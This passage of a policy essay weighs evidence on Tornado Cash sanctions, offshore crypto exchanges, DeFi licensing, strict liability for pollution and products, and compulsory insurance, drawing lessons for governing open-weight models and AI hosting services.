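The studies disagree more seriously about the money in the pools, which matters because a mixer with little traffic can still hide a payment if it holds enough deposits. Brownworth and colleagues found that the three smaller pools held more on average after the sanctions than before, while the 100-ether pool held less. Users withdrew heavily at first, but deposits built up again during 2023. The comparison favours the later period because the earlier average goes back to January 2020, when the pools were new. The 100-ether pool also holds most of the money, and the study's estimates for all four pools add up to a net fall of about 2,000 ether.

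Cristodaro and colleagues report a much worse outcome, in which the Ethereum pools had held more than 200,000 ether, lost over two-thirds of it within 18 months and were still shrinking in June 2025, but their own table makes this hard to believe. Subtracting withdrawals from deposits leaves about 148,000 ether in the pools in June 2025, whereas losing two-thirds of 200,000 would leave about 67,000. The 100-ether pool alone still had 1,294 unclaimed deposits. Some of those depositors may have lost their codes or be afraid to withdraw, but a criminal moving 100 ether could still hide among many other deposits.

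The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025. The Zurich paper's abstract says that activity "partially recovered", but the body reports no visible rebound in any of its measures on any of the three blockchains. The body is more reliable because it reports each measure separately. However, the study has only three months of data from after the sanctions were lifted, so it could not have detected a slow recovery.

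Neither study shows how much money laundering the sanctions prevented. Both count only activity in Tornado Cash's own contracts, so a thief who switched to another service would look the same as one who gave up. Cristodaro and colleagues left out copies of Tornado Cash, had no unsanctioned mixer to compare it with, and say that nobody knows how much mixing moved elsewhere. Thieves do have other routes. The *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026), from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, describes one case. Hackers took about $292 million from the DeFi service KelpDAO in April 2026, lost about $75 million of it to freezes, and laundered the rest through a service called THORChain. Law-abiding users also had the most reason to leave Tornado Cash, so criminal use may have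 fallen by less than 72%.

### Who stopped handling the payments

Several parties handle a payment on Ethereum. Companies called builders gather transactions into blocks and offer them to a proposer, a participant whom the system picks at random to add the next block to the ledger. The other computers on the network, called nodes, then check the block. Builders, proposers and nodes could each refuse to handle Tornado Cash transactions. Brownworth and colleagues call a refusal cooperation with the sanctions rather than compliance, because they could not tell which participants were American and therefore bound by them.

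Researchers found that cooperation with the sanctions on Tornado Cash weakened with distance from the user. Users reacted most, builders were divided, and proposers did not change their behaviour. The two largest proposers, which together added about 40% of blocks, accepted Tornado Cash transactions throughout, while some others never did. No node appears to have rejected a block over the sanctions. Blocks containing Tornado Cash transactions paid proposers 15% to 23% less in fees, so money does not explain the refusal to cooperate. Two of the researchers conclude in Liberty Street Economics that some large participants value resistance to censorship for its own sake.

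Many builders changed their minds when the law became clearer. Six Ethereum users had sued the Treasury soon after the sanctions began, arguing that it had no power to sanction software. On 17 August 2023 a federal judge ruled for the Treasury, and by the end of the month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had begun excluding Tornado Cash transactions. After that, Titan Builder, which made about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks, handled nearly all the Tornado Cash traffic that still went through large builders.

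Tornado Cash traffic hardly fell. On the study's estimates, about 1.4% of blocks contained a Tornado Cash transaction just before the ruling, and the ruling reduced this by only about 0.2 percentage points, an effect of borderline statistical significance. An earlier study, which Brownworth and colleagues cite, found that sanctioned transactions were delayed by a few seconds. Because one sizeable builder, Titan, was still willing to include these transactions, the other builders' refusal affected which company carried the payments more than whether the payments went through. Brownworth and colleagues stress that this was fragile, because users would have had to rely on much smaller builders if Titan had also refused.

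The measures that reduced use were probably those closer to the user. The main Tornado Cash websites went offline, so only people who could reach the contracts another way could still use them. Some exchanges blocked transactions involving Tornado Cash addresses, and major wallets (apps for holding and sending crypto) disabled access or displayed warnings. Cristodaro and colleagues add that prominent developers publicly distanced themselves from the service, and that each user who left made the pools less private for those who stayed. They offer these as explanations and did not test them separately. They also suggest that BNB Smart Chain and Polygon were affected nearly as much as Ethereum because the same wallets serve all three.

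### Suing the software and prosecuting its makers

In November 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling in the Treasury's favour in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions statute lets the Treasury block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property, because nobody could own them or stop anyone else from using them, and it left any gap in the law for Congress to fill. The Treasury lifted the sanctions four months later. By then they had been in force for more than two and a half years and most of the users had gone, so the sanctions had much of their effect before the court found them unlawful.

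Regulators have done better against people who keep some control. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose members run software by voting, usually with tokens that anyone can buy. A company called bZeroX handed its trading software to a group later known as Ooki DAO, and its founders advertised the move as a way to avoid US derivatives law. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which enforces that law, sued the DAO itself. In June 2023 a federal judge held that the DAO was a "person" that could break the law, and ordered it to pay more than $643,000. FATF notes that the founders had in practice kept control through their own tokens, and that the ruling carries little weight as a precedent because the DAO never appeared in court.

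Prosecutors have also charged developers personally. On 6 August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder of Tornado Cash, of conspiring to operate an unlicensed money transmitting business. Most US states require such businesses to hold a licence and post a bond. The jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate sanctions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Prosecutors sought a retrial on those charges. In August 2026 the judge moved it to 26 April 2027, with Storm's motion for acquittal still undecided, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). More than four years after the sanctions, the courts had still not settled whether Storm was responsible for what criminals did with the software.

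The founders of another mixer, Samourai Wallet, were easier to prosecute because they had promoted it to criminals on a darknet forum. Samourai facilitated more than $237 million in illegal transactions. In November 2025 the two founders were sentenced to five and four years in prison, and they have paid more than $6 million in forfeited fees. Iceland supplied data from Samourai's server there, and Portugal extradited one of the founders. An operator in a country that refuses requests for data or extradition would have been much safer from prosecution.

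The US House of Representatives passed the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act in July 2025 and sent it to the Senate. Under the House bill, developers who do not control other people's funds would not count as money transmitters merely because they publish or maintain software. A similar test of control for AI would distinguish a developer that has published a model's weights and can do nothing further from a host that runs the model and can cut off a customer.

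### Exchanges that operate from abroad

Most people buy and sell cryptocurrency through an exchange, an ordinary company with bank accounts, though often not in the country where its customers live. FATF's standards require each country to license the crypto businesses based there, and allow it to license foreign ones that serve its residents. FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Off-shore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes how some companies avoid supervision. When French officials asked one company in France about certain customers, it said they belonged to another branch of the group, and in several instances that branch was in a country with little or no crypto regulation. In Spain, a supposed foreign branch turned out to be an independent data-processing company, which disputed the officials' right to question it. Other exchanges appoint a local compliance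 officer with limited access to customer information.

Even so, the United States has made foreign exchanges pay very large sums. OKX, one of the world's largest, is based in the Seychelles. It sought out American customers despite its policy of blocking them, let customers trade without proving their identity until November 2022, and had staff who advised Americans on how to get round its checks with false information. In February 2025 it pleaded guilty to operating an unlicensed money transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million. Binance, the largest exchange, had pleaded guilty in November 2023 to charges that included sanctions violations and agreed to pay about $4.3 billion, and its founder resigned as chief executive.

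Both companies were rich, had well-known owners and wanted American customers, so they had good reason to settle. But enforcement was slow. OKX's violations began in 2017, eight years before its plea. It is also hard to say how well the threat works on smaller exchanges with less to lose. FATF reports that foreign crypto exchanges in India commonly sign up customers with few or no identity checks, take deposits through the domestic payment system and pay money out through locally registered businesses. Indian banks and payment companies can therefore cut off these exchanges, even if the exchanges ignore Indian regulators.

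Many countries do not try to regulate foreign crypto companies. A survey by FATF (2026) found that 39 of the 114 jurisdictions with licensing rules required at least some foreign providers to hold a licence, only two more than a year earlier. The share of responding jurisdictions that ban crypto businesses wholly or partly rose from 11% in 2023 to 23% in 2026.

FATF gives two different accounts of whether countries enforce these bans. In its key findings, it says that they have made no progress in punishing illegal operators. Later, it says that 16 of the 21 jurisdictions with a complete ban had taken some supervisory or enforcement action, up from 9 of 17 a year earlier. These figures come from governments' own answers, which nobody checked. They also count any country that has taken a single action, so they do not show that the bans keep people from trading.

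### Licensing services that claim to have no owner

With DeFi, a regulator first has to work out whether anyone controls the service. FATF's standards cover anybody with "control or sufficient influence" over a service, even if it is marketed as decentralised. Signs of control include being able to change or pause the contracts, set fees, run the main website or outvote the other members, and receiving a large share of the income. FATF says that governments should license or register these people. If nobody has control, or the people who do can't be identified, FATF recommends working through the businesses around the service instead.

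Few governments have licensed a DeFi service. Of the 142 that answered the survey's questions on DeFi, 26 had assessed its risks, four had introduced licensing or registration requirements, and two had licensed or registered a service. In the same group, 132 governments, or 93%, had not identified any service in their territory that met FATF's test. A law firm's summary, A&O Shearman's *FATF report on regulatory challenges from decentralised finance* (2026), describes about 93% as not having applied the standards to qualifying services. That reading may be too harsh, because some of these governments may have nothing to license. DeFi is concentrated, with North America and Europe accounting for about 60% of activity and the twelve largest services holding over 60% of the money. But governments that have not looked for qualifying services cannot know whether they have any. The successes are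 also modest. The only DeFi service operating from Bermuda asked for a licence itself, and may serve no more than 1,000 active users.

The businesses around DeFi offer more means of control. FATF estimates that about 90% of the assets in DeFi are stablecoins, tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The companies that issue the main stablecoins can freeze them. Exchanges can also freeze stolen money when a thief tries to turn it into ordinary currency, but FATF warns that this control will weaken if people can spend cryptocurrency without converting it.

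### How far the comparison with AI holds

Crypto has no obvious equivalent of a model that someone downloads once and runs at home. Even a mixer that nobody controls depends on other people every time someone uses it.

| What the user needs | Tornado Cash | Downloaded AI model | AI service hosted abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to process each request | Ethereum's builders, proposers and nodes | The user's own computer, or a rented one | The host's servers |
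| Other users | Yes, to provide a crowd to hide in | No | Only to keep the host in business |
| A way in | A website or wallet, unless the user has the skill to do without | A repository or another copy, once | A website or API, every time |
| A record of use | Public ledger | None outside the user's machine, unless it is rented | The host's logs |
| A way to collect the proceeds | Usually an exchange | Depends on the crime | Depends on the crime |

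The most important difference is probably that Tornado Cash needs many users, while a downloaded model works equally well however many other people have stopped using it. When the sanctions frightened some people away from Tornado Cash, the service became less useful to the rest, and more of them left. A government that sanctioned an open-weight model should therefore expect use to fall by less than 72%, at least among people who already had a copy. It would also struggle to measure the fall. The New York and Zurich researchers could count every deposit because the ledger is public, but nobody can count the requests people make to models on their own machines.

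Measures aimed at the websites and repositories people use to get access may carry over better to AI. Tornado Cash lost users when its websites disappeared, although the contracts still worked. Removing a model from the main repositories might similarly put off people who lack the skill or determination to find it elsewhere. The effect would be greatest on people who had not yet downloaded the model and weakest on professional criminals, who need to find a copy only once.

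Large models can require rented machines, which puts cloud providers in a position somewhat like that of Ethereum's builders. The builders' record is discouraging, because when companies making 89% of blocks refused Tornado Cash transactions, the remaining traffic mostly went through the one that did not. Someone seeking to misuse a model would likewise need only one willing cloud provider. Refusals by cloud providers could still do more good, since switching providers takes more effort than waiting a few seconds for another builder, and the customer has to pay and perhaps show identification. How much more depends on whether the most permissive provider operates where the authorities can act against it.

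Crypto regulation can itself help against some AI misuse. FATF reports that ransomware groups, which lock a victim's files and demand money to release them, mainly ask for payment in cryptocurrency and often use mixers to hide it. If an exchange or stablecoin issuer freezes the ransom, the attacker loses it whether the attack used an open model, a stolen account or no AI at all. Freezing payments has no effect on attackers who want to cause damage and aren't seeking payment.

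The exchange cases are a closer match for AI services hosted abroad. A large foreign host that wants American or European business customers is in much the same position as OKX or Binance, and the threat of losing those customers could make it accept rules or pay penalties. The resellers of model access that Zhang and colleagues studied are in a different position, because anonymous individuals ran nearly all of them and could close one service and open another far more easily than a global exchange could.

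Nearly all of these cases concern licences and sanctions, so they are weak evidence on whether liability or insurance would have worked better. The penalties went to governments, and the charges against OKX, Storm and Ooki DAO did not depend on proof that a particular victim had suffered a loss. Some victims have also sued, with mixed results. After a thief took about $55 million from bZx, the trading service that became Ooki, users sued for negligence. In March 2023 a federal judge in California let the claim proceed against people who held the DAO's voting tokens, on the theory that they were business partners, each of whom could owe the whole debt. Investors who had bought fraudulent tokens on Uniswap, a decentralised exchange, sued the company that developed it, but Judge Katherine Polk Failla, who also presides over Storm's case, dismissed their suit in August 2023. She reasoned that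 developers of software with lawful uses were not responsible for the frauds that strangers committed with it.

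## Does strict liability make dangerous industries safer?

American environmental law provides one of the best-studied tests of strict liability. The 1980 federal law known as Superfund makes companies pay to clean up toxic sites they helped to create, however careful they were. Many states then passed smaller versions for sites outside the federal programme. Under these laws, 27 states held polluters strictly liable in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. Elsewhere the state had to prove negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Economists could therefore compare spills under the two rules. Federal strict liability applied everywhere, so the comparison can show only what the state rules added to it.

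### Chemical spills under the two rules

Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, counted chemical spills at factories and other fixed sites in every state from 1987 to 1995, using reports to the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). After adjusting for the number of factories, the amount of hazardous waste, population density and other differences, they estimated that states with strict liability had 30% to 70% more spills of most chemicals. They seem to have read the regression coefficients as percentages. Converted properly, the coefficient for chlorine implies about twice as many spills.

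Much of this gap reflects the larger number of factories in strict-liability states. When Alberini and Austin analysed the two groups of states separately, they predicted about the same number of acid spills for an average state under either rule (a median of 9.5 a year under strict liability and 10.9 under negligence). The two groups differed more in which factories had the spills. Under strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of small plants (those with fewer than 20 employees) was associated with about 1.1% more acid spills, while the number of larger plants had no clear effect. Under negligence, acid spills rose with the number of larger plants instead. Chlorine spills also rose with the number of small plants under strict liability. Alberini and Austin also claim a similar contrast between the two rules for ammonia, but their test statistic is 3.43, below the 5.99 required for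 statistical significance.

The amount polluters might have to pay also seems to have mattered. Among strict-liability states, acid spills were roughly a fifth lower where the state could claim punitive damages from uncooperative polluters, and lower by a similar amount where polluters had to compensate victims. This fits Shavell's prediction that companies take more care when they expect to pay more.

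A state may also have adopted strict liability because its industries were already dangerous, which would make the law look harmful even if it worked. Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, found that states with more past spills and injuries were more likely to adopt it. They therefore used several methods to estimate its effect on the number of people injured in spills. The estimated effect was an increase under some methods and a decrease under others.

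| How the effect is estimated | Injuries under strict liability, compared with negligence |
|---|---|
| Comparing states, adjusted for industry and population | 2.2 times as many |
| The same, also allowing for permanent differences between states | 42% more |
| Replacing the actual law with each state's predicted chance of adopting it | About 63% fewer |

For the last estimate, they predicted each state's chance of having strict liability from its past spills, industry, education and politics, then tested whether injuries were lower where that chance was higher. The paper describes the result as half as many injuries, but its coefficient implies a fall of slightly more than 60%. The method assumes that whatever predicts the law has no separate connection with current injuries. Past spills hardly meet that condition, since a state with leaky factories last year probably still has them. This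 flaw would tend to make strict liability look worse than it is, so it does not easily explain the favourable result. But the estimates range from twice as many injuries to fewer than half, so the result depends heavily on the method.

A simpler calculation suggests a much smaller benefit. Within strict-liability states, injuries fell by about 2% for each year the law had been in force, or about 10% over five years. That figure is not adjusted for nationwide safety improvements, which could account for some or all of the decline.

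In the journal version, also called *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (2002) conclude that strict liability reduced the frequency and severity of releases, while small firms had more releases in states that used it. Their reading of the evidence is reasonable, though I would not put a number on the benefit.

### How risk moves to companies with few assets

Large companies may have moved dangerous work to small ones to avoid liability, which could explain the spills at small plants. A company's owners normally lose only what they have invested in it, even when the owner is another company. A chemical manufacturer with $500 million can therefore hand a dangerous process to a separate company with $2 million. The manufacturer still gets its chemical, but victims can usually collect only from the smaller company, which is judgment-proof.

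Alberini and Austin describe the case of Life Sciences Products, a small company that two former Allied Chemical employees owned and ran. In 1973 Allied subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to the company. Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, and fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The EPA ordered the plant dismantled and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was by then worth $32 and never paid.

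Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that the use of small firms to evade liability was widespread. They studied work that can cause disease many years later, which gives a company time to close or pay out its money before anyone sues. Using data on small firms entering American industries between 1967 and 1980, they found that after potential liability to workers rose sharply, more small firms entered industries where workers were more often exposed to carcinogens. Brooks (2002), in *Liability and Organizational Choice*, quotes their estimate that the incentive to evade liability had produced "roughly a 20 percent increase" in the number of small American corporations.

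That is a very large effect for one cause to have on a whole economy. The 1970s also brought new federal rules on workplace safety and pollution, and some safety rules exempt small firms, so hazardous industries could have attracted small firms for other reasons. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) offers a further explanation that doesn't depend on large companies moving hazardous work into small firms. A small firm that would go bankrupt after an accident can charge lower prices than a rival that would have to pay for the harm in full. If large firms have no advantage in production or safety, the small ones eventually drive them out.

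The opposite can also happen in their model. Suppose a firm doubles in size and spends the same amount on safety per machine. If each machine then has at most half as many accidents, the larger firm has no more accidents in total but can spread their cost over twice the output. Liability then favours large firms, even though small ones can avoid paying some of the damages.

The spill data do not show how much risky work moved to small firms. Small plants made up about two-thirds of factories in both strict-liability and negligence states, and their share rose only from 67% to 70% between 1987 and 1995. Alberini and Austin treat this as evidence against a wave of new small companies, but they could not check whether existing small firms had taken on riskier work, because the EPA's reports rarely identified the company responsible.

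### What happened when courts protected parent companies

A Supreme Court decision provides better evidence on whether companies take less care when somebody else bears the loss. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent company pay for a bankrupt subsidiary's pollution if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely could have. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected those tests and held that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site itself. The decision changed the law in some parts of the country but made little difference where courts already protected parents.

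*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2020) compared subsidiaries' plants in the two areas, drawn from a sample of 6,953 parent companies. It could compare plants that had the same parent or used the same chemical, which removes many of the differences that can distort comparisons between states. In the five years after the decision, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The affected plants also made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution.

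Output and employment did not measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from weaker precautions rather than more production. It was concentrated in subsidiaries with weaker finances, as the theory predicts, because a parent's liability matters only when the subsidiary cannot pay. Investors apparently also saw the benefit to parents, since shares in the most exposed parents rose about 1% around the time of the court hearing.

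The study concerns who pays for a subsidiary's pollution, so it does not compare strict liability with negligence. It does show that companies respond to the prospect of paying for harm, though the response can be fairly modest. Parent companies can also run out of money. Akey and Appel note that the EPA claimed $4.8 billion from Lyondell Chemical and $3.6 billion from Asarco, but recovered only a fraction after both filed for bankruptcy. Some companies prepare for such claims by moving old environmental liabilities into new companies that cannot afford them. *Environmental Spinoffs* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2020) calls this practice an apparently "egregious attempt to avoid legal obligation".

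### Why oil companies kept their tankers

Higher liability does not always push dangerous work towards poor companies. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress responded with tougher liability for spills, and 20 of the 23 coastal states set no limit on what a company might have to pay. The industry predicted that responsible shippers would leave American waters to poorly funded owners of old ships. Brooks found that the major oil companies instead carried more of their own crude oil in those waters, both in total and as a share of shipments.

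Brooks explains this with a numerical example. A job is worth $100 unless there is an accident, which does $1,000 of damage. Proper care costs $10 and leaves a 1% chance of an accident, while minimal care costs $2 and leaves a 2% chance. A rich company doing the job itself takes proper care and expects to make $79. If it hires a contractor with only $500, the contractor takes minimal care, and the two companies together expect to make $86, because victims bear about half of any damage.

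A court might make the rich company pay whatever the contractor cannot. Contracting out is no longer worthwhile once the chance of that reaches 70%. If the damage doubles to $2,000, the threshold drops to about 57%. But if the rich company is certain to avoid paying, doubling the damage raises its gain from contracting out from $7 to $17. Higher liability therefore discourages contracting out when courts can often make the company that ordered the work pay, and encourages it when they cannot.

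Oil companies had reason to doubt that using someone else's ships would protect them from the consequences of a spill. Some states extended liability to the owners of the cargo, and courts could hold a company responsible for a contractor it controlled. Customers might also blame a famous brand for a contractor's spill. Still, several companies sold shipping businesses, and many moved their American shipping into separate subsidiaries, often with unfamiliar names. Exxon renamed its shipping subsidiary Sea-River but denied doing so to avoid liability.

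Other shipowners did divide their assets. According to figures that van ’t Veld and his co-authors cite, single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers in American trade in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. Most of that period preceded the new law, so the law cannot explain the whole rise. Neither these figures nor Brooks's main finding shows whether liability reduced spills, because both concern who carried the oil.

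### Suppliers that stop supplying

Companies can also respond to liability by leaving a market, which may deprive people of useful products. This happened with medical implants. In the 1980s a small company called Vitek made jaw implants that contained Teflon, a general-purpose material from the chemical company DuPont. Many of the implants failed, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied only a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. DuPont won nearly all the cases, but defending them took years and cost tens of millions of dollars. DuPont and other large suppliers restricted sales of materials for permanent implants because the small revenue did not justify the risk.

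In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, the economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after the suits. Implant patenting fell by roughly a third relative to the other devices, but the suppliers' own patenting of these materials did not fall significantly. Most of the measured loss of innovation was therefore among the suppliers' customers. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials and parts from most such suits, unless they had made or sold the implant themselves or had failed to meet the buyer's specifications.

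Patents are an imperfect measure of what patients lost. Some of the missing implants might have been dangerous, and the study does not count injuries that the suppliers' withdrawal prevented. But DuPont could do little to make Vitek's design safer, so refusing to sell was the main precaution it could take.

Liability can encourage innovation when a company controls the design of its product. *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (Viscusi and Moore, 1993) compared manufacturers' liability costs with their research spending. At the sample's average liability costs, liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%, but at very high costs the effect became negative. The increase was tied more closely to product research than to research on manufacturing methods, which is consistent with companies looking for safer designs. The comparison is weaker evidence of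 cause than the implant study, because companies with risky products may also do more research for other reasons.

In a separate study of tort reform, Galasso and Luo similarly found that medical device patenting tended to fall when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals. A hospital that faces smaller damages has less reason to pay for safer equipment, so inventors have less reason to develop it. Liability can therefore encourage or discourage innovation in the same industry, depending partly on whether the company facing the claims can choose a safer product.

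Childhood vaccines show how far lawsuits can shrink a market. According to the Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), makers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced only nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American makers left the market. The remaining one, Lederle, estimated its potential liability at 200 times its annual sales, and its production problems in 1984 caused shortages.

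Congress created a no-fault compensation programme in 1986, and it began accepting claims in 1988. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards, at 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. A family does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If the child suffers a listed injury within a set period after vaccination, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. Families must generally apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer, and under *Bruesewitz* they cannot sue over a vaccine's design.

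This arrangement makes manufacturers' costs predictable and makes it easier for victims to get paid, but it removes much of the incentive that liability creates to design safer vaccines. Like a flat insurance premium, the tax is the same for a safer and a more dangerous vaccine against the same disease. Safety then depends mostly on regulators, who decide which vaccines may be sold and monitor their side effects. A government can accept the weaker incentive more easily for a product it already inspects closely and wants nearly every child to receive.

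### What this predicts for AI

The spill and pollution studies concern harm from a company's own operations or those of its subsidiaries. Such a company can stop a leak directly by fitting a better valve, but an AI host can only make a crime harder for a customer to commit, and a customer blocked by one host can try another. The studies therefore help predict how carefully AI companies will behave under liability, but not how many attacks that care would prevent.

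Large hosts with money to lose would probably screen customers more closely and invest more in detecting misuse. The *Bestfoods* evidence suggests this change could be real but modest. Screening may also favour large hosts, because a company can build a detection system once and use it for many customers. If the savings are big enough, liability could concentrate hosting in companies that can afford to pay damages, as van ’t Veld and his co-authors found in their model.

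But risk could move to small hosts faster than it moved to small chemical firms. An AI host can rent its computers and own almost nothing, whereas a tanker owner risks losing at least the ship. A large developer or cloud company could serve risky customers through a separate company with few assets. Brooks's example suggests that this would be less attractive if courts could often make the larger company pay the damages the smaller one couldn't cover.

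Developers of open-weight models are more like DuPont. They supply a general-purpose product, cannot control what strangers do with it, and may earn nothing from a download. Heavy liability could lead solvent developers to stop releasing weights, and small companies and researchers who depend on those models would lose them. If developers beyond the law's reach continued to publish comparable models, misusers would lose much less.

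The comparison with DuPont is limited because AI developers design the product themselves. Before release, they can test what a model enables people to do, leave some dangerous material out of its training, or withhold the weights. Liability could improve those decisions, whereas suing DuPont could not improve Vitek's jaw implant. But it could also stop useful releases if courts made developers pay even for crimes that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Viscusi and Moore's results suggest that the amount of liability matters as well as who bears it, but a legislature cannot use their figures for manufacturers to determine the level at which liability for AI becomes harmful.

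## Does compulsory insurance reduce harm or only pay for it?

Compulsory insurance is meant to ensure that victims get paid, but many of its supporters also expect it to prevent harm. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers already do much of what safety regulators do, and sometimes do it better. An insurer that underestimates a risk loses money, while a government agency that makes the same mistake doesn't pay for the damage. Insurers therefore have good reason to learn which precautions work and to get their customers to take them.

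Ben-Shahar and Logue's summary for the Cato Institute says insurers reduce harm by offering discounts for safety equipment, sending engineers to inspect landfills, and refusing to pay customers who lied on their applications. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models. They also often take 20% off the premium of a driver who installs Lojack, a transmitter that helps to recover a stolen car. Lojack also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so too few drivers would buy it without the discount. Ben-Shahar and Logue also like that premiums are flexible. A building code requires sprinklers in every building it covers, but an insurer can offer a discount for sprinklers and let each owner decide whether they are worth the cost.

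In 2022 two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, replied that insurers seldom make their customers safer than they would be without insurance. Trout lists the failures that critics cite. Some insurers have charged too little to win customers, and some have encouraged policyholders to tick boxes or hide information instead of reducing risk.

Much of the disagreement is about what to compare insurance with. Suppose a group of uninsured companies would have 100 accidents a year. Full insurance at a flat price makes them less careful, and accidents rise to 130. The insurer then starts inspecting them and offering discounts for safety, and accidents fall to 110. That is 20 fewer than under flat-price insurance, but still 10 more than with no insurance. Listing the useful things insurers do therefore cannot show whether insurance reduces accidents overall. It is most likely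 to do so where uninsured companies are already careless, for instance because they are judgment-proof.

### Fuel tanks in Michigan

Petrol stations are an unusually good source of evidence on how insurance prices affect safety. Many once stored fuel underground in bare steel tanks, which rust and can leak into drinking water. Cleaning up a large leak can cost more than a small station is worth. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency therefore required tank owners to have at least $1 million of cover for each leak, from either an insurer or a state fund.

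Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds. Owners typically paid $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition, and a fuel tax covered most of the cost. By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois could not pay their claims. Illinois raised its fuel tax, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims and made owners buy private insurance from July 1995.

Private insurers charged according to risk. One large insurer's 2004 prices ran from $185 a year for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) calculated that, at such prices, a station with three 25-year-old single-walled tanks would save about $3,300 in premiums by replacing them now instead of a year later. Replacing them early would cost the owner about $2,700, mainly in interest. Under a state fund, it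 would cost the same but save nothing in fees. Private insurers could also refuse the worst risks. In 1997, one of three insurers the study compared would not cover a typical system of bare steel tanks from 1975.

Yin and colleagues then compared leaks in the three states before and after Michigan's change.

| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
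|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (state fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (state fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell everywhere, partly because federal rules were forcing owners to upgrade or close old tanks. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's. Yin and colleagues estimate that the difference amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

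The estimate of 3,200 assumes that Michigan's leak rate would otherwise have fallen by as many leaks per 100 sites as Illinois's. But Michigan started with older tanks and more leaks, so its rate may have had further to fall anyway. If, without private insurance, it would have fallen by the same percentage as its neighbours' rates, then the insurance prevented roughly 1,600 to 2,000 leaks, or about a quarter of the leaks Michigan would otherwise have had.

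About half of Michigan's advantage over Illinois came from stations that stayed open throughout the period. At these stations, the number of tanks over 20 years old did not change in Michigan but rose by 31% in Illinois. The other half came from stations that eventually closed, because Michigan's owners shut down leaky sites sooner. Stations closed at almost the same rate in both states, so the improvement did not come from closing more of them.

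Insurers raise premiums after a leak, so some Michigan owners might not have reported theirs. Yin and colleagues think this unlikely, since an owner who hid a leak risked a fine of $11,000 a day and would probably be caught when selling the site or replacing the tank. The study has a more serious weakness, which is that only one state changed its system. Anything else that made Michigan's tanks safer after 1995 would look like an effect of insurance. Nine more states later closed their funds, and Yin and colleagues suggest repeating the study there.

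The study also compares two kinds of insurance, because owners had to have cover both before and after the change. It is therefore good evidence that risk-rated premiums can bring 130 accidents down to 110, but not that they can bring the number below 100. A related article, *Can environmental insurance succeed where other strategies fail*, explains why insurance might achieve that further reduction for tanks. Small owners can be judgment-proof, and they ignore safety rules because agencies cannot monitor every firm. On this account, uninsured owners would have been careless too.

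### Car insurance and road deaths

For car insurance, states with a mandate can be compared with states without one, and the results are less encouraging. Massachusetts made liability insurance compulsory for drivers in 1927. By 1975, 22 states had done so, and by 1997, 45 had. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, used the different dates and data from 1970 to 1998 to estimate the laws' effects. They adjusted for income, crime and other differences, including permanent ones between states.

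They found that compulsory insurance reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from an average of about 13%, so the laws got roughly one uninsured driver in five to buy insurance. The laws had no clear effect on road deaths. The main estimate was a small fall, and an estimate using only the years close to each law's adoption was a small rise, but neither was statistically significant.

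Cohen and Dehejia nevertheless conclude that insurance makes drivers less careful. They use compulsory-insurance laws to isolate the drivers who bought insurance only because they had to, and estimate that each one-percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers increases road deaths by about 2%. The journal version (2004) also reports that insurance increases road deaths.

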